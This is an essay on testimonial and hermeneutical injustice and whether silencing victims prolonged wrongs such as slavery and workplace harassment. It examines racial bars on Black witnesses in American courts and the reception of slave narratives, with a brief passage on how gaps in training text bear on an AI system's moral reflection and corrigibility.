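# Silenced victims and moral blind spots: testimony and epistemic injustice from slavery to AI

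## The claim, and the two kinds of injustice it rests on

Many practices that almost everyone now condemns, including slavery, once had the support of sincere, educated and otherwise decent people. A moral blind spot is a serious wrong that sincere and reflective people fail to recognise as wrong. While these practices lasted, most of their victims could not speak to people with power, were not believed, or described what had happened to them in terms their hearers did not understand. One explanation for such blind spots is the claim that this silencing, an injury in itself, also helped to cause the moral error. On this view, the powerful would have seen the wrong sooner if they had heard the people they wronged.

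The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who later became a clergyman, was deeply religious and had no scruples about the slave trade. He came to look back on it with horror only later in life, once the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously. If the claim is right, the people in the hold could have told him what was wrong with his trade, but he didn't treat anything they said as a reason to stop. Newton's case also complicates the claim, because he had seen the ships himself and surely knew about the chains and deaths. So if silencing explains his blindness, it must have affected whose suffering and whose protest he took seriously.

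The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who opens a lecture on moral progress with Newton's story, defends a general version of the idea in *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014). She argues that people can test moral principles by trying to live by them, and that they are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can help set up the test and interpret the results. Her evidence is the end of slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where freed people fought over the terms of free labour and so shaped what others took freedom to mean. Abolition alone cannot establish a rule about how moral errors end, so the claim needs testing on other wrongs.

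### Testimonial injustice

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of the philosopher Miranda Fricker's (2007) book on epistemic injustice, her name for wrongs that people suffer specifically as knowers. Testimonial injustice means giving a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants because of prejudice about who they are. The credibility deficit is the difference between the credibility a speaker deserves and the lower credibility they get. If the evidence makes a witness's story 80 per cent likely and a juror treats it as 40 per cent likely, the deficit is 40 points, although Fricker doubts that anyone can measure such things precisely. Even a small deficit can do great damage if it stops the hearer from accepting a story they would otherwise have believed.

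A credibility deficit is a testimonial injustice only when prejudice causes it. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a new acquaintance, finds him listed under medical sciences, and so discounts his opinion on a technical question in moral philosophy, not realizing that he is a medical ethicist. Her mistake is innocent, and even a careless search would not have made it a testimonial injustice, because prejudice played no part in it.

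Fricker's main example is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Robinson, a young Black man, is tried in Alabama in 1935 on a charge of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, proves that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a boyhood accident with machinery. This ought to clear him, but the all-white jury convicts him. Almost anything he says in court makes matters worse. His defence depends on saying that Mayella tried to kiss him, but the jury will take him for a presumptuous liar if he does. The prosecutor treats his running from the house as a sign of guilt. When Robinson explains that he did odd jobs for Mayella unpaid because he felt sorry for her, he loses what trust he had, because white people in that town do not allow a Black man to pity a white woman.

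Fricker insists that the jurors "really do find him guilty", rather than privately thinking him innocent and convicting him anyway. She points to the words that Finch mutters at the end of his speech, "In the name of God, believe him", which would be a strange plea to make to jurors who already believed Robinson. This reading matters because a cynical jury would know the truth and not care, so it would have no blind spot to explain. Fricker can settle the question, as far as it can be settled, by interpreting a novel, but nobody can do the same for a real jury or a real parliament. In Fricker and Law's *Think Interview* (2023), she explained that her book makes almost no direct claims about which groups have in fact been wrongly disbelieved, so the historical evidence has to come from elsewhere.

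Fricker calls testimonial injustice systematic when the same prejudice affects people in court, at school and at work, as does the racial prejudice that leads to Robinson's conviction. She calls it incidental when the prejudice affects them in only one part of their lives, as when referees at a scientific journal dogmatically dislike a research method and discount everyone who uses it. She also considers the opposite error, credibility excess. Someone whom everybody has believed too readily since childhood may become dogmatic and unresponsive to criticism. If that is right, the same social order that denies some people a hearing also makes others worse at listening, so one would expect moral blind spots to last.

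### Hermeneutical injustice

Hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means "to do with interpretation") occurs when a group cannot make its experience understood because it was excluded from shaping shared concepts, leaving a gap in them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of post-partum depression before medicine recognised it. Doctors and patients both lacked the concept, but only the patients suffered for it. Their husbands and doctors viewed them with suspicion.

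Fricker's central case is Carmita Wood, a Black woman who began work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) retells what followed. A promotion brought Wood into regular contact with a distinguished professor, who would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers. The strain gave her chronic arm pain. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and resigned in 1974. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left. Wood did not know how to describe what had happened and could only say that her reasons were "personal". The office refused her claim. The following year she took her case to Lin Farley, who taught a course on women and work at Cornell. While preparing publicity for a public meeting, Farley and her colleagues coined the term "sexual harassment".

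In Fricker's interpretation, Wood could not make the official understand her experience, or fully understand it herself, because women had played too small a part in forming the concepts everyone shared. Several critics reject the claim that Wood did not fully understand her experience. Clanchy notes that they find it hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to seek out a feminist activist and her discussion group in particular. Clanchy regards Wood's failure to make the official understand as fairly uncontroversial.

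A document from the time casts some doubt on that too. In *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, a press release about Wood's appeal, Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné (1975) wrote that the state unemployment service had ruled that the harassment, and the illness it caused, did not give Wood good cause to leave. By their account, it was the service that called her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling". If so, officials understood her story well enough to reject it, and the case looks less like a missing concept than a complaint that nobody in authority thought important. Wood herself said clearly of the pinching, leering and the rest, "These conditions are as intolerable as poor lighting, safety hazards or insufficient ventilation." But she said this in April 1975, after she had begun working with Farley's group, and the three activists were campaigning to get the ruling reversed.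 Their release cannot show what Wood was able to say to an official the year before.

### Barred, disbelieved, or not understood

Someone who suffers a wrong can go unheard because a law or custom keeps her from speaking, because people hear her but don't believe her, or because they believe her but don't grasp what her story means. Fricker's theory deals most directly with disbelief, but she extends it to people whose opinion nobody seeks. *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities* (Medina 2013) quotes her on the tendency for some groups "simply not to be asked for information", which Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice. A formal legal bar is cruder still, since even an unprejudiced judge would have to send the witness away.

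In practice these often occur together. Fricker's lecture *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* discusses the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager whom a gang of white teenagers stabbed at a London bus stop in April 1993. His friend Duwayne Brooks, also Black, was with him and was the chief witness. Sir William Macpherson's inquiry found that the one senior officer who arrived before the ambulance did not try to find out from Brooks what had happened. No officer suggested taking Brooks along to search the area, although he knew where the attackers had last been. The police hardly questioned him, and when he spoke unasked, they took his distress for aggression and seem not to have believed him. Incompetence may account for part of this, but Fricker argues that racial stereotyping was the cause, and that it deprived the police of evidence they needed.

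Medina adds a subtler restriction, in which hearers accept people as informants who supply facts when asked, but give them no part in posing the questions or interpreting the answers. A group in that position can put many true statements on record and still have no say in what others conclude from them.

A person can also fully understand her own experience, and share the concepts for it with everyone around her, but still be unable to make an employer or the police understand it. In Fricker and Law's interview, Fricker acknowledged that those who lack the relevant concepts "may like it that way". Theorists of actively maintained ignorance make this possibility central to their work.

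### Four steps, and four rival explanations

That victims went unheard while a wrong continued does not show that the silence prolonged the wrong. To support the claim, a case has to pass four steps:

1. The wronged knew something that others did not.
2. They were unheard.
3. The error persisted because of that.
4. Hearing them changed judgement.

The first step can hold even if victims are wrong about some things. In her lecture *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker quotes the French philosopher Simone Weil, who held that those who crush others feel nothing and that only the person crushed feels what is happening. Fricker concludes that people at the bottom of a social order are often better placed to see how it works, though their position never guarantees that they will. The third step is the hardest to establish because it depends on what would have happened if people had listened.

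Sexual harassment is a fair first test of the argument. One of Farley's colleagues, Karen Sauvigné, recalled that every woman in their circle had experienced something like it and that none had ever told anyone. Baker (2005), in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*, records that 275 women came to the public meeting in May 1975 and about twenty testified. Wood was one of them, and *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), the transcript, also includes testimony from three waitresses, a factory shop steward and an assistant professor. That August, Nemy reported in *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work* that more than 70 per cent of 185 women surveyed had experienced harassment. Many of them had filled in the questionnaire at a meeting on the subject, so the figure cannot be generalised to all working women. Over half of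 those who had complained through official channels said that nothing was done. This evidence appears to support the first two steps of the argument.

The third step does not. According to Baker, six federal district courts issued opinions on such cases between 1974 and 1976, and five of them held that harassment was not sex discrimination. Three of those five rulings came in 1976, after the new term had reached the national press, and the courts still treated harassment as a personal and isolated problem. Having a name for the wrong and a hearing in court was not enough. Appeal courts began to reverse these rulings in July 1977, and Baker gives the activists' publicity some of the credit, which is evidence for the fourth step. But the women had other help. Some of the Black plaintiffs drew on existing law against racial harassment, and Spottswood Robinson, who wrote the first appeal ruling,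 had been a leader in the civil rights movement.

Four rival explanations compete with the claim in cases like this. The simplest is that people who gain from a practice defend it out of self-interest, whatever they hear. The second is indifference. On this view, the powerful knew what they were doing to others and did not care, so they would have learned nothing new from more testimony. This rival is the most damaging to the claim because it denies that there was a blind spot. The third is implausibility. Some true reports lie so far outside a hearer's experience that a fair-minded person would doubt them whoever brought them, and on Fricker's definition such doubt is innocent error. The fourth is lack of power, where people believed the victims and condemned the wrong but could not stop it.

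These explanations can be hard to tell apart, and more than one may be true. A planter who profits from slavery has a strong motive for keeping enslaved people out of court. Silencing them is then how he protects his interests, and the remaining question is whether slavery would have lasted as long without that silencing. Officials who hide witnesses from inspectors presumably know they have something to hide, which counts against any blind spot of their own. Hiding witnesses also suggests that the officials expected the public to object if it found out.

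The same problem arises for an AI system that engages in moral reflection, which means checking its own values by reasoning over its beliefs, principles and evidence. A language model, a program that learns from enormous quantities of text, takes most of that material from what people happened to write down and keep. If a group's testimony is missing from the text, or survives only in the words of those who dismissed it, the model could reason very carefully, reach a consistent view and still be wrong, much as a devout slave trader could. Further reflection on the same material might only make it more confident. This bears on corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by its legitimate overseers. A system that cannot find its blind spots by reflection seems to have some reason to accept correction from its overseers, though they may have failed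 to hear the same people.

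## 1705–1872: courts that refused Black witnesses

A competency rule is a legal rule about who may give evidence at all, not about how much anyone believes it. If one side calls a witness from an excluded class and the other side objects, the judge must send her away before she testifies. The jurors never hear her, so her exclusion doesn't depend on their giving her too little credit.

Sixteenth-century English courts also barred many kinds of witness for reasons other than race, and for a long time criminal defendants could not call sworn witnesses. Judges relaxed these limits over the following centuries, as they came to trust cross-examination to expose lies and juries to recognise them. American legislators were adding racial bars while other rules of evidence were becoming less strict.

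In October 1705, the Virginia General Assembly barred "popish recusants convict, negroes, mulattoes and Indian servants, and others, not being christians" from being witnesses in any case. (Popish recusants were Catholics who refused to attend the established church.) The ban appears in a long procedural statute, *An act for establishing the General Court*, just after a clause that let Quakers affirm instead of swearing. The list mixes race with religion, and its wording leaves some doubt about whether it covered baptised Black people.

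Eighteen years later, in *An Act directing the trial of Slaves, committing capital crimes* (1723), which Encyclopedia Virginia reprints, the legislators complained that they could not punish secret plots among enslaved people, because under their own rule the only people who knew of the plots were "not accounted legal evidence". They therefore let Black and Indian people testify when a slave was on trial for his life. A non-Christian witness who lied would have both ears nailed to the pillory and cut off, and receive thirty-nine lashes. The same act protected any owner who killed a slave while punishing him, unless a "lawful and credible witness" swore that the killing was deliberate. The people most likely to have seen such a beating were not lawful witnesses against the owner. The legislators probably did not think Black testimony was worthless, since they accepted it in trials that could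 end in a slave's execution.

In *Collins v. Hall* (1793), Chief Justice Read of the Delaware Supreme Court said that the state's policy had always been to keep Black people from citizenship and from giving evidence where whites were concerned.

### The Wythe trial

George Wythe signed the Declaration of Independence and taught Thomas Jefferson law. On 25 May 1806, he and two free Black members of his household fell violently ill at his house in Richmond, Virginia, probably because someone had put arsenic in the breakfast coffee. Michael Brown, a youth Wythe was educating, died a week later, and Wythe died a week after that. Lydia Broadnax, the cook, survived but lost most of her sight. Suspicion fell on Wythe's great-nephew, George Wythe Swinney, who had been forging Wythe's cheques and stood to inherit much of his estate.

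According to Wythepedia's *Lydia Broadnax*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about Wythe, Broadnax had watched Swinney at breakfast time that morning as he poured himself coffee and threw a small piece of white paper into the fire. The day before, she had found him going through Wythe's desk and reading the will. She did not claim to have seen him poison the pot: "I didn't see him, but it looks monstrous strange."

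The jury never heard this. On 2 September it acquitted Swinney of killing Wythe after a few minutes, and the court dropped the charge of killing Brown before it went to trial. The Richmond *Enquirer* reported that some of the strongest testimony had come from Black people, whom the law did not allow to testify against a white man. William Wirt, a prominent lawyer, had predicted in June that Swinney would escape for this reason, and by September he was one of Swinney's two defence lawyers.

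Hemphill (1955), the historian who rediscovered the records of the preliminary hearings, considers it unproven that the bar on Black witnesses caused the acquittal. His *Examinations of George Wythe Swinney for Forgery and Murder* points out that no record of the trial itself survives, that no known witness had seen Swinney poison anything, and that the doctors had skipped simple tests that would almost certainly have settled whether the bodies contained arsenic. Wythepedia's *Death of George Wythe* puts more weight on the bar, since only Broadnax could connect Swinney with the coffee pot; without her, it reports, the prosecution fell back on a weak story about poisoned strawberries. But she could only have added one more piece of circumstantial evidence, and jurors who doubted there had been any poison might have acquitted him anyway.

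People in Richmond learned of the evidence against Swinney despite the bar on Black testimony. Colonial Williamsburg's *Unheard Witness* (2024) notes that at a preliminary hearing in June, Edmund Randolph, a white lawyer who also later defended Swinney, repeated something "old Lydia" had told him about further signs of poison. Hemphill could find no one except the jurors, in 1806 or since, who had said they thought Swinney was not a murderer. Broadnax's own account survives only because George Wythe Munford, the son of one of Wythe's students, published his version of it almost eighty years later. In her letters, she mentions the poisoning only to explain her near-blindness when asking Jefferson for money.

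### Ohio and California

Racial bars on testimony also existed outside the slave states. Slavery was illegal in Ohio, but from April 1807 the state stopped Black people from testifying in any case with a white party, as Biddle (2025) describes in *Ohio’s “Black Laws”*. He draws on an 1835 report by the Ohio Anti-Slavery Society. In one case, a judge turned away eight Black men who had seen a white man murder a Black man, and the killer went free. In another, white robbers looted a Black family's home and one of them confessed, but they went free because the family could not swear that the stolen goods were theirs. The society was campaigning against these laws and presumably chose the worst cases, though even a few would show what the rule permitted.

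In the early 1840s, a group of white men shot Charles Scott, a free Black man, dead at his cabin near Cincinnati. He had sued them for jailing him as a runaway slave. His wife and a friend of mixed race saw the killing. His wife could not testify, but the judge decided from the friend's complexion that she was more white than Black and let her speak. The killers were convicted on her testimony.

Ohio's legislators had already considered softening the rule in about 1832, with a bill to let a Black man testify if a white man vouched for him. A Dayton newspaper asked white labourers whether they were ready to share their political rights, their homes and their trades with Black people. Its objection was about rank, not whether Black witnesses told the truth. The bill narrowly failed, and the bar on testimony lasted until 1849.

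California's version, passed in 1850, barred Black, mixed-race and Indian people from testifying for or against a white person but did not mention the Chinese. In 1853 a court convicted George Hall, a white man, of murdering Ling Sing, a Chinese miner, after three Chinese witnesses testified to the killing. The judge sentenced Hall to death, remarking that the law protected everyone regardless of race. On appeal in *People v. Hall* (1854), Chief Justice Hugh Murray held that the ban also applied to Chinese people, which in effect freed Hall.

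Murray called the Chinese notorious liars and warned that people who could testify would soon expect to vote, sit on juries and become judges. The trial court had believed the Chinese witnesses enough to sentence a white man to death, so it had not shown what Fricker calls a credibility deficit. Murray's higher court then barred their testimony. A white man could still be convicted of killing a Chinese man if there were white witnesses or other good evidence, but he now ran much less risk if he attacked when no white person was watching.

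### The exceptions

Some slave states heard free Black witnesses. Louisiana did so by statute. Delaware, Maryland and Washington, D.C. each did so in part or for a time, perhaps because so many of their Black residents were free: by 1860, 92 per cent in Delaware, 78 per cent in Washington and 49 per cent in Maryland. Where many free Black people lived among whites, a court that refused to hear them repeatedly lost evidence that everybody knew existed. But numbers cannot be the whole explanation, because the figure in Louisiana was only 5 per cent.

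Delaware's *An Act to allow free black persons and free mulattoes* (1799), transcribed by the Nabb Research Center, opens by conceding that barring Black testimony had caused "great injustice and many inconveniences." The act let free Black people testify in criminal cases if no competent white witness had been present, or if those who had been were dead or out of the state. It did not extend this right to enslaved people, and it barred any Black witness from testifying that a white man was the father of an illegitimate child. The paternity exception suggests that legislators expected such testimony.

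The Superior Court of Delaware's *State v. Whitaker* (1840) tested the act. Gangs were seizing free Black people in Delaware and selling them into slavery further south. The prosecution called William Clarkson, the Black boy the defendants had allegedly kidnapped. The defence objected that Clarkson was not needed because David Walton, a white accomplice whom the state had not indicted, was in court and able to testify. The judge let Clarkson testify, reasoning that otherwise a kidnapper could silence his victim by taking a white accomplice along, and that the more white men joined in a crime, the safer they would all be.

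Delaware judges continued to stretch the act to admit Black testimony. In *State v. Cooper* (1842), an assault case, the Superior Court of Delaware first rejected a Black witness because two white people had been present. It allowed the testimony after learning that one had been drunk and the other had missed part of the fight. In *State v. Downham* (1858), the same court heard a Black man who had not seen the killing. He testified that the defendant had told him on the road to Dover that he had "shot the hawk", and that the hawk was a man called Cæsar Lewis.

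Maryland moved in the opposite direction because of a badly drafted sentence. Its act of 1717 barred slaves, free Black people and the mixed-race children of white women from testifying in cases involving white people, but added the words "during his Time of Servitude", which could apply to every free Black person or only to the children of white women. Benjamin Banneker, the Black mathematician, had testified in such cases without objection, but in 1810 Maryland's highest court refused to let his sister, Minta Black, do the same. Washington had inherited the act, and Judge William Cranch had concluded there in 1808 that colour alone did not disqualify a witness. Other Washington judges did not always follow him, and the question stayed open until Congress abolished racial tests for witnesses there in 1862. Cranch was a Federalist from Massachusetts, and a colleague who ruled the other way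 was a slaveowner from Virginia. The judges' politics seem to explain the difference better than anything about the witnesses.

### The Civil Rights Act and *Blyew*

On 9 April 1866 Congress passed the Civil Rights Act, which gave citizens of every race the same right as white citizens to "give evidence" in every state. The Act also let federal courts take over any case "affecting persons" who could not enforce their rights under it in a state court.

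States complied slowly, or only in part. That October the Texas legislature agreed to hear Black witnesses when the accused or the victim was Black. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Texas Passes Law Restricting Black People From Testifying in Court Proceedings*, they still could not testify in a civil suit between white people, or against a white person accused of any other crime. Virginia did not grant Black witnesses full equality until April 1867, when the General Assembly's *An Act concerning Colored Persons as Witnesses* repealed earlier laws on Black testimony and made Black witnesses competent "as if they were white".

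In California the act had the perverse effect of leaving Chinese crime victims with less protection. By then, state law explicitly barred Chinese people from testifying against white defendants. In 1869 the California Supreme Court considered the case of a man of mixed race, born in the United States, who had been indicted for robbing Ah Wang, a Chinese man. Every witness was Chinese. The majority reasoned that Congress had given Black citizens the full benefit of laws that protected whites, including immunity from Chinese testimony, so the defendant went free.

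*Blyew v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in April 1872, began with an attack on the night of 29 August 1868 at the cabin of Jack Foster, a Black man in Kentucky. According to the Court's report, neighbours found Foster, his wife Sallie and his blind mother, Lucy Armstrong, hacked to death. Foster's teenage son Richard had crawled to a neighbour's house with fatal wounds. Before he died two days later, he made a statement implicating two white men, John Blyew and George Kennard. His younger sister Laura survived and could testify, but Kentucky courts heard Black witnesses only in cases against Black people or in civil suits among them. Federal prosecutors took the case instead, and the jury heard Laura and convicted both men of Armstrong's murder.

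Kentucky paid for lawyers to get the conviction overturned. They argued that if a Black witness was enough to remove a case from the state's jurisdiction, any white criminal could escape Kentucky's courts by making sure a Black person saw him. This argument reverses the *Whitaker* problem. The government's lawyers asked the judges to imagine white men massacring half a Black congregation in front of a hundred survivors, none of whom could testify.

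The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Kentucky by six votes to two. Justice William Strong held that a criminal case affects only the government and the accused. He reasoned that witnesses had no more stake in it than any other citizen, and that Armstrong could not be affected because she was dead. He decided only that the federal court had no jurisdiction and did not endorse Kentucky's rule, but without federal jurisdiction that rule would have kept Laura from testifying. Justice Joseph Bradley replied in dissent that a prosecution for murdering a Black woman plainly affected her and everyone of her race, because the fear of punishment protected them. He wrote that protecting a wounded victim but not a dead one would put "a premium on murder".

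Kentucky abolished its bar the same year. A state jury convicted Kennard in 1876. Another convicted Blyew in about 1890, after an earlier jury had failed to agree and he had spent years on the run. Both men received life sentences and were later pardoned.

### Ignorance, impunity or a distorted record

The first two of the four steps are easy to support, at least inside the courtroom. Broadnax, Clarkson, Laura Foster and the witnesses to Ling Sing's death knew things about a crime that a court needed to know, and the rule silenced them or threatened to.

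The claim's third step requires the rule to have kept people in error, but most of the evidence suggests that they were not in error about the facts. Richmond thought Swinney guilty. Virginia's legislators knew in 1723 that their rule hid plots from them, and Delaware's called its effects unjust in 1799. In 1857 a Baltimore newspaper cheerfully reported that Black testimony, which no court could hear, had confirmed a recent verdict. Even Strong wrote that judges could not be expected to be ignorant of how state courts treated Black people. The rule mainly produced impunity, because it gave white people who knew what had happened a lawful reason to do nothing. This looks more like self-interest and indifference than a blind spot.

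People further away may still have been ignorant of some of these crimes. A legislator who had never met the witnesses would have learned about such crimes partly from verdicts, which left out many of them. None of these cases proves that this happened.

On the fourth step, hearing Black witnesses changed verdicts. Delaware convicted Joseph Johnson, a notorious kidnapper, in 1822 after his victim testified, and the federal jury in Kentucky convicted on evidence that included a Black girl's testimony. It is much less clear that hearing them changed anyone's view of slavery or race. Delaware's courts heard free Black witnesses for more than sixty years, and in that time its legislators forbade free Black people to own guns and let magistrates hire out those without work. The legislators never abolished slavery, and did not ratify the Thirteenth Amendment, which ended it, until 1901.

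That may be an unfair test, because a witness at a trial answers questions about one crime, and nobody asked William Clarkson what he thought of a state where a boy could be kidnapped and sold. He was what Medina calls an informant, with no say in the questions. Formerly enslaved people who wanted to put the larger question to white readers did so in published slave narratives.

The damage to the written record is easier to establish. Where a judge refused to hear a witness, the file may record an acquittal but nothing of what she would have said. Anyone who later relies on such a file, including a developer who trains a language model on old law reports, lacks her testimony. Broadnax's story survived because her employer was famous. Biddle does not name the eight men who saw a murder in Ohio, or the man they saw killed.

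## 1787–1865: slave narratives, and whether they helped end slavery

A slave narrative is the life story of someone who lived in slavery and got out. The narrator wrote or dictated it for readers who mostly had never seen a plantation. These narratives began to matter in British politics in the late 1780s and in American politics in the 1830s. Unlike a witness in court, a narrator could describe her whole life and say what she thought of slavery itself.

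Defenders of slavery addressed the same readers. In *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), the abolitionist Theodore Weld listed the claims that people in the free states kept hearing: slaveholders were famously kind, nobody harms his own property, northern visitors came home reporting good treatment, and the slaves themselves agreed. In the Prindle Institute interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson adds that slaveholders filled volumes with the claim that their slaves were happier than northern wage workers, whom employers could dismiss in a recession. Many of these claims were about what enslaved people felt and wanted, which they themselves knew better than anyone else.

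### What the narrators told their readers

Kidnappers seized Ottobah Cugoano in what is now Ghana when he was about 13. In 1787 he published *Thoughts and Sentiments* in London, attacking slavery and the slave trade. Defenders of the trade often said that Africans sold their own wives and children. Cugoano replied that nothing distressed his people more than losing their relatives. Two years later Olaudah Equiano published his *Interesting Narrative*, which describes people dying in the foul air of a slave ship's hold and sailors flogging him for refusing to eat. The American abolitionist Theodore Weld later recalled that slave traders had answered similar charges from the British campaigner Thomas Clarkson with affidavits and pamphlets claiming good accommodation on board.

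In *The History of Mary Prince, a West Indian Slave* (1831), Mary Prince recalls that her mother, dressing her and two of her sisters to be sold at market in Bermuda, said she was shrouding them. Mary was sold for £57 in local currency, about £38 sterling, and her sisters went to different owners. Later owners took her to London, where she left them and dictated her story. She wanted people in England to "hear from a slave what a slave had felt and suffered". She said that a man who says slaves are happy "is either ignorant or a lying person", and that she had never heard a white man say it until she came to England.

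That remark bears on whether there was a blind spot. If Prince was right, West Indian planters made a claim in England that they did not bother to make at home, where everyone could see it was false. The planters were lying, but some of the English people who believed them were honestly mistaken. Documenting the American South's introduction to *The History of Mary Prince, a West Indian Slave* also describes English readers as largely unaware of the atrocities.

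Frederick Douglass, who escaped from Maryland in 1838, explained why enslaved people so often told strangers that they were content. In his *Narrative* (1845), a rich planter named Colonel Lloyd meets one of his many slaves on the road. The man does not recognise Lloyd and, when asked whether the colonel treats him well, says no. A few weeks later he is chained and sold to a Georgia trader. Others learned from such cases to praise their masters to anyone who asked. A northern visitor could therefore question enslaved people carefully and still come home sincerely believing that they were content. Douglass had also heard northerners cite the slaves' singing as proof that they were happy, and he explained that they sang most when they were most unhappy.

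Harriet Jacobs published *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* in 1861 under the name Linda Brent. Her master had pursued her sexually from her mid-teens, and she hid from him for almost seven years in a crawlspace under her grandmother's roof. She pointed out that the law gave a child its mother's status, so an owner who fathered children by enslaved women added to his property. She made herself clear to readers who had no term like "sexual harassment".

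### Vouching for the narrator

Slave narratives seldom reached white readers without a white person vouching for them. Thomas Pringle was secretary of the Anti-Slavery Society but published Prince's *History* privately. Susanna Strickland, a guest in his house, took down Prince's words, then cut repetitions and corrected the worst of the grammar. Pringle questioned Prince on every detail, with help from a man who had lived in Antigua when she did. He sent proofs to acquaintances of her owner, John Wood, and delayed publication for a fortnight to wait for their corrections. A clergyman corrected small points about her baptism and his Sunday school. A woman who had been the Woods' guest insisted that Prince had grossly misrepresented them, but refused to put anything in writing.

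After publication, people wrote to ask whether Prince had scars. Pringle's wife and three other women examined her body, for the second time, and signed a letter describing her back as "chequered" with the marks of flogging. Prejudice may not explain all of this caution. Pringle expected readers who knew little of slavery to find the cruelty too shocking to believe, and he referred them to similar cases on public record. This implausibility explanation would apply to a white witness too, though a white witness would probably not have been physically examined.

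Editing also left things out, though Pringle assured readers that the book omitted no fact of importance. When Wood sued Pringle for libel in 1833, Prince testified that she had told Strickland about a sexual relationship with a white captain in Antigua, which the *History* does not mention. An editor who wanted respectable readers to believe her had an obvious reason to leave it out.

Two leading white abolitionists, William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, introduced Douglass's *Narrative*. Douglass spoke so well that audiences had begun to doubt he had ever been a slave, so he named his owners in print, at the risk of recapture. A white man from Maryland then wrote to a newspaper that he had known Douglass as a slave and that Douglass was far too ignorant to have written the book. Douglass thanked him for confirming that he had been a slave. In his second autobiography, published in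 1855, Douglass recalled that his white colleagues had told him to give the facts while they took care of "the philosophy". They were treating him as what Medina calls an informant, even while they campaigned for his freedom.

Vouching did not always work. Lydia Maria Child, a well-known white author, edited Jacobs's book and signed its introduction, but for much of the twentieth century many scholars thought the book was fiction, and some thought Child had written it. In the 1980s, the literary scholar Jean Fagan Yellin used letters and local records to show that Jacobs had written it and that its events were largely true.

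### James Williams and Equiano's birthplace

The American Anti-Slavery Society published the *Narrative of James Williams* in February 1838. According to Susanna Ashton's *Re-collecting Jim*, in Commonplace, the society believed it was the first full-length book by an escaped slave and mailed a copy to every member of Congress. The poet John Greenleaf Whittier had written down the story, and Documenting the American South's *Narrative of James Williams, an American Slave* notes that white professional men attested to Williams's "evident candor". The book went through three printings in six months, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Narrative of James Williams*.

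Then J. B. Rittenhouse, a newspaper editor in Greene County, Alabama, where Williams had set much of the story, wrote that no slaveholder with the name Williams gave had recently moved there and that no party of 200 slaves had arrived. *A “Doubtful Character”* (Wingert, 2017) describes how quickly the book lost support. Whittier still believed most of the story but wrote that "our cause needs no support of a doubtful character". The society stopped selling the book on 25 October. By then Williams had left the country, and nobody could question him.

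For most of the next 175 years, scholars regarded him as a fraud who might never have been a slave. In an annotated edition of *Narrative of James Williams, an American Slave*, Trent (2013) used runaway advertisements, court cases and estate inventories to show that he had been one. His name was Shadrach Wilkins, and he had changed the names of his owners and the counties where they lived. According to Wingert's summary, he was hiding that his Virginia owner had sold him to Alabama after a plot to poison a neighbouring planter, for which two other slaves were hanged. He was also hiding his later work with a white swindler, who "sold" him to one buyer after another, helped him escape each time and shared the money with him.

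Rittenhouse was therefore right about the facts he checked, and people could doubt the book without being prejudiced. But many wrongly concluded that Williams had never been a slave. Any fugitive had good reason to change names, since the real ones could lead slave-catchers to him, but readers wanted names they could check. The Encyclopedia of Alabama reports that after the scandal, abolitionists limited former slaves to bare facts and added more elaborate certificates to their accounts.

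One narrator met the new standard. In August 1838 an antislavery newspaper in Maine began printing the recollections of an unnamed runaway from South Carolina. In a sequel, he placed a slave dealer's house on the right-hand side of King Street as one enters Charleston from the country. Ashton found the property record, which confirmed the location. She also found a December 1837 advertisement for a runaway called Jim that lists the same chain of owners as the narrative.

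Scholars still disagree about where Equiano was born. In 1792 two London newspapers alleged that he came from a Danish island in the West Indies and had never lived in Africa. He replied by appealing to people who had known him when he first reached England, speaking only an African language. The literary scholar Vincent Carretta revived the question in 1999 with two documents that both place his birth in Carolina, a London baptismal record of 1759 and a ship's muster roll of 1773. The historian Paul Lovejoy argues that Equiano was born in Africa, because he knew too much about Igbo life to have invented his childhood, and that his godparents may have supplied the birthplace at his baptism. Morgan (2006), in *Morality and slavery*, cites the dispute as an example of how a morally charged subject makes historians' views shift.

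If Carretta is right, Equiano wrote the famous slave-ship chapter without having made the voyage, probably from what other Africans told him. The chapter would still preserve their testimony, but secondhand and falsely presented as his own experience. Equiano's later life, including his years in the navy and the purchase of his freedom, is much better documented.

### Weld calls the slaveholders as witnesses

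Seven months after withdrawing Williams's book, the American Anti-Slavery Society published Weld's *American Slavery As It Is*, which relied mainly on the words of slaveholders. In a notice at the front, the society reasoned that they would hardly lie to disgrace themselves, and it invited doubters to read the original newspapers at its New York office. The Williams scandal may have encouraged this approach, but Thomas (1950) gives a more practical reason in the biography *Theodore Weld*. Weld had asked abolitionists for eyewitness accounts and received fewer than he wanted, so he bought old southern newspapers that a New York reading room was throwing out.

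His wife, Angelina Grimké, and her sister Sarah spent six months searching them, averaging more than six hours a day. The family counted 20,000 papers in the attic before they stopped. The most useful items were advertisements for runaways, in which owners described brands, cropped ears and scarred backs so that strangers could recognise their property. Monique Prince's introduction to *American Slavery As It Is* also mentions some testimony from freed people.

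The book sold 22,000 copies in four months and more than 100,000 in a year. One abolitionist reported that slaveholders he met on his travels called its cases lies until he gave them the names and dates of the southern newspapers they came from. Thomas thinks *Slavery's Excesses* would have been a fairer title. When Weld asked a friend from Kentucky to describe cruelties he had seen himself, the friend replied that he had seen so few that his account would make them seem rare.

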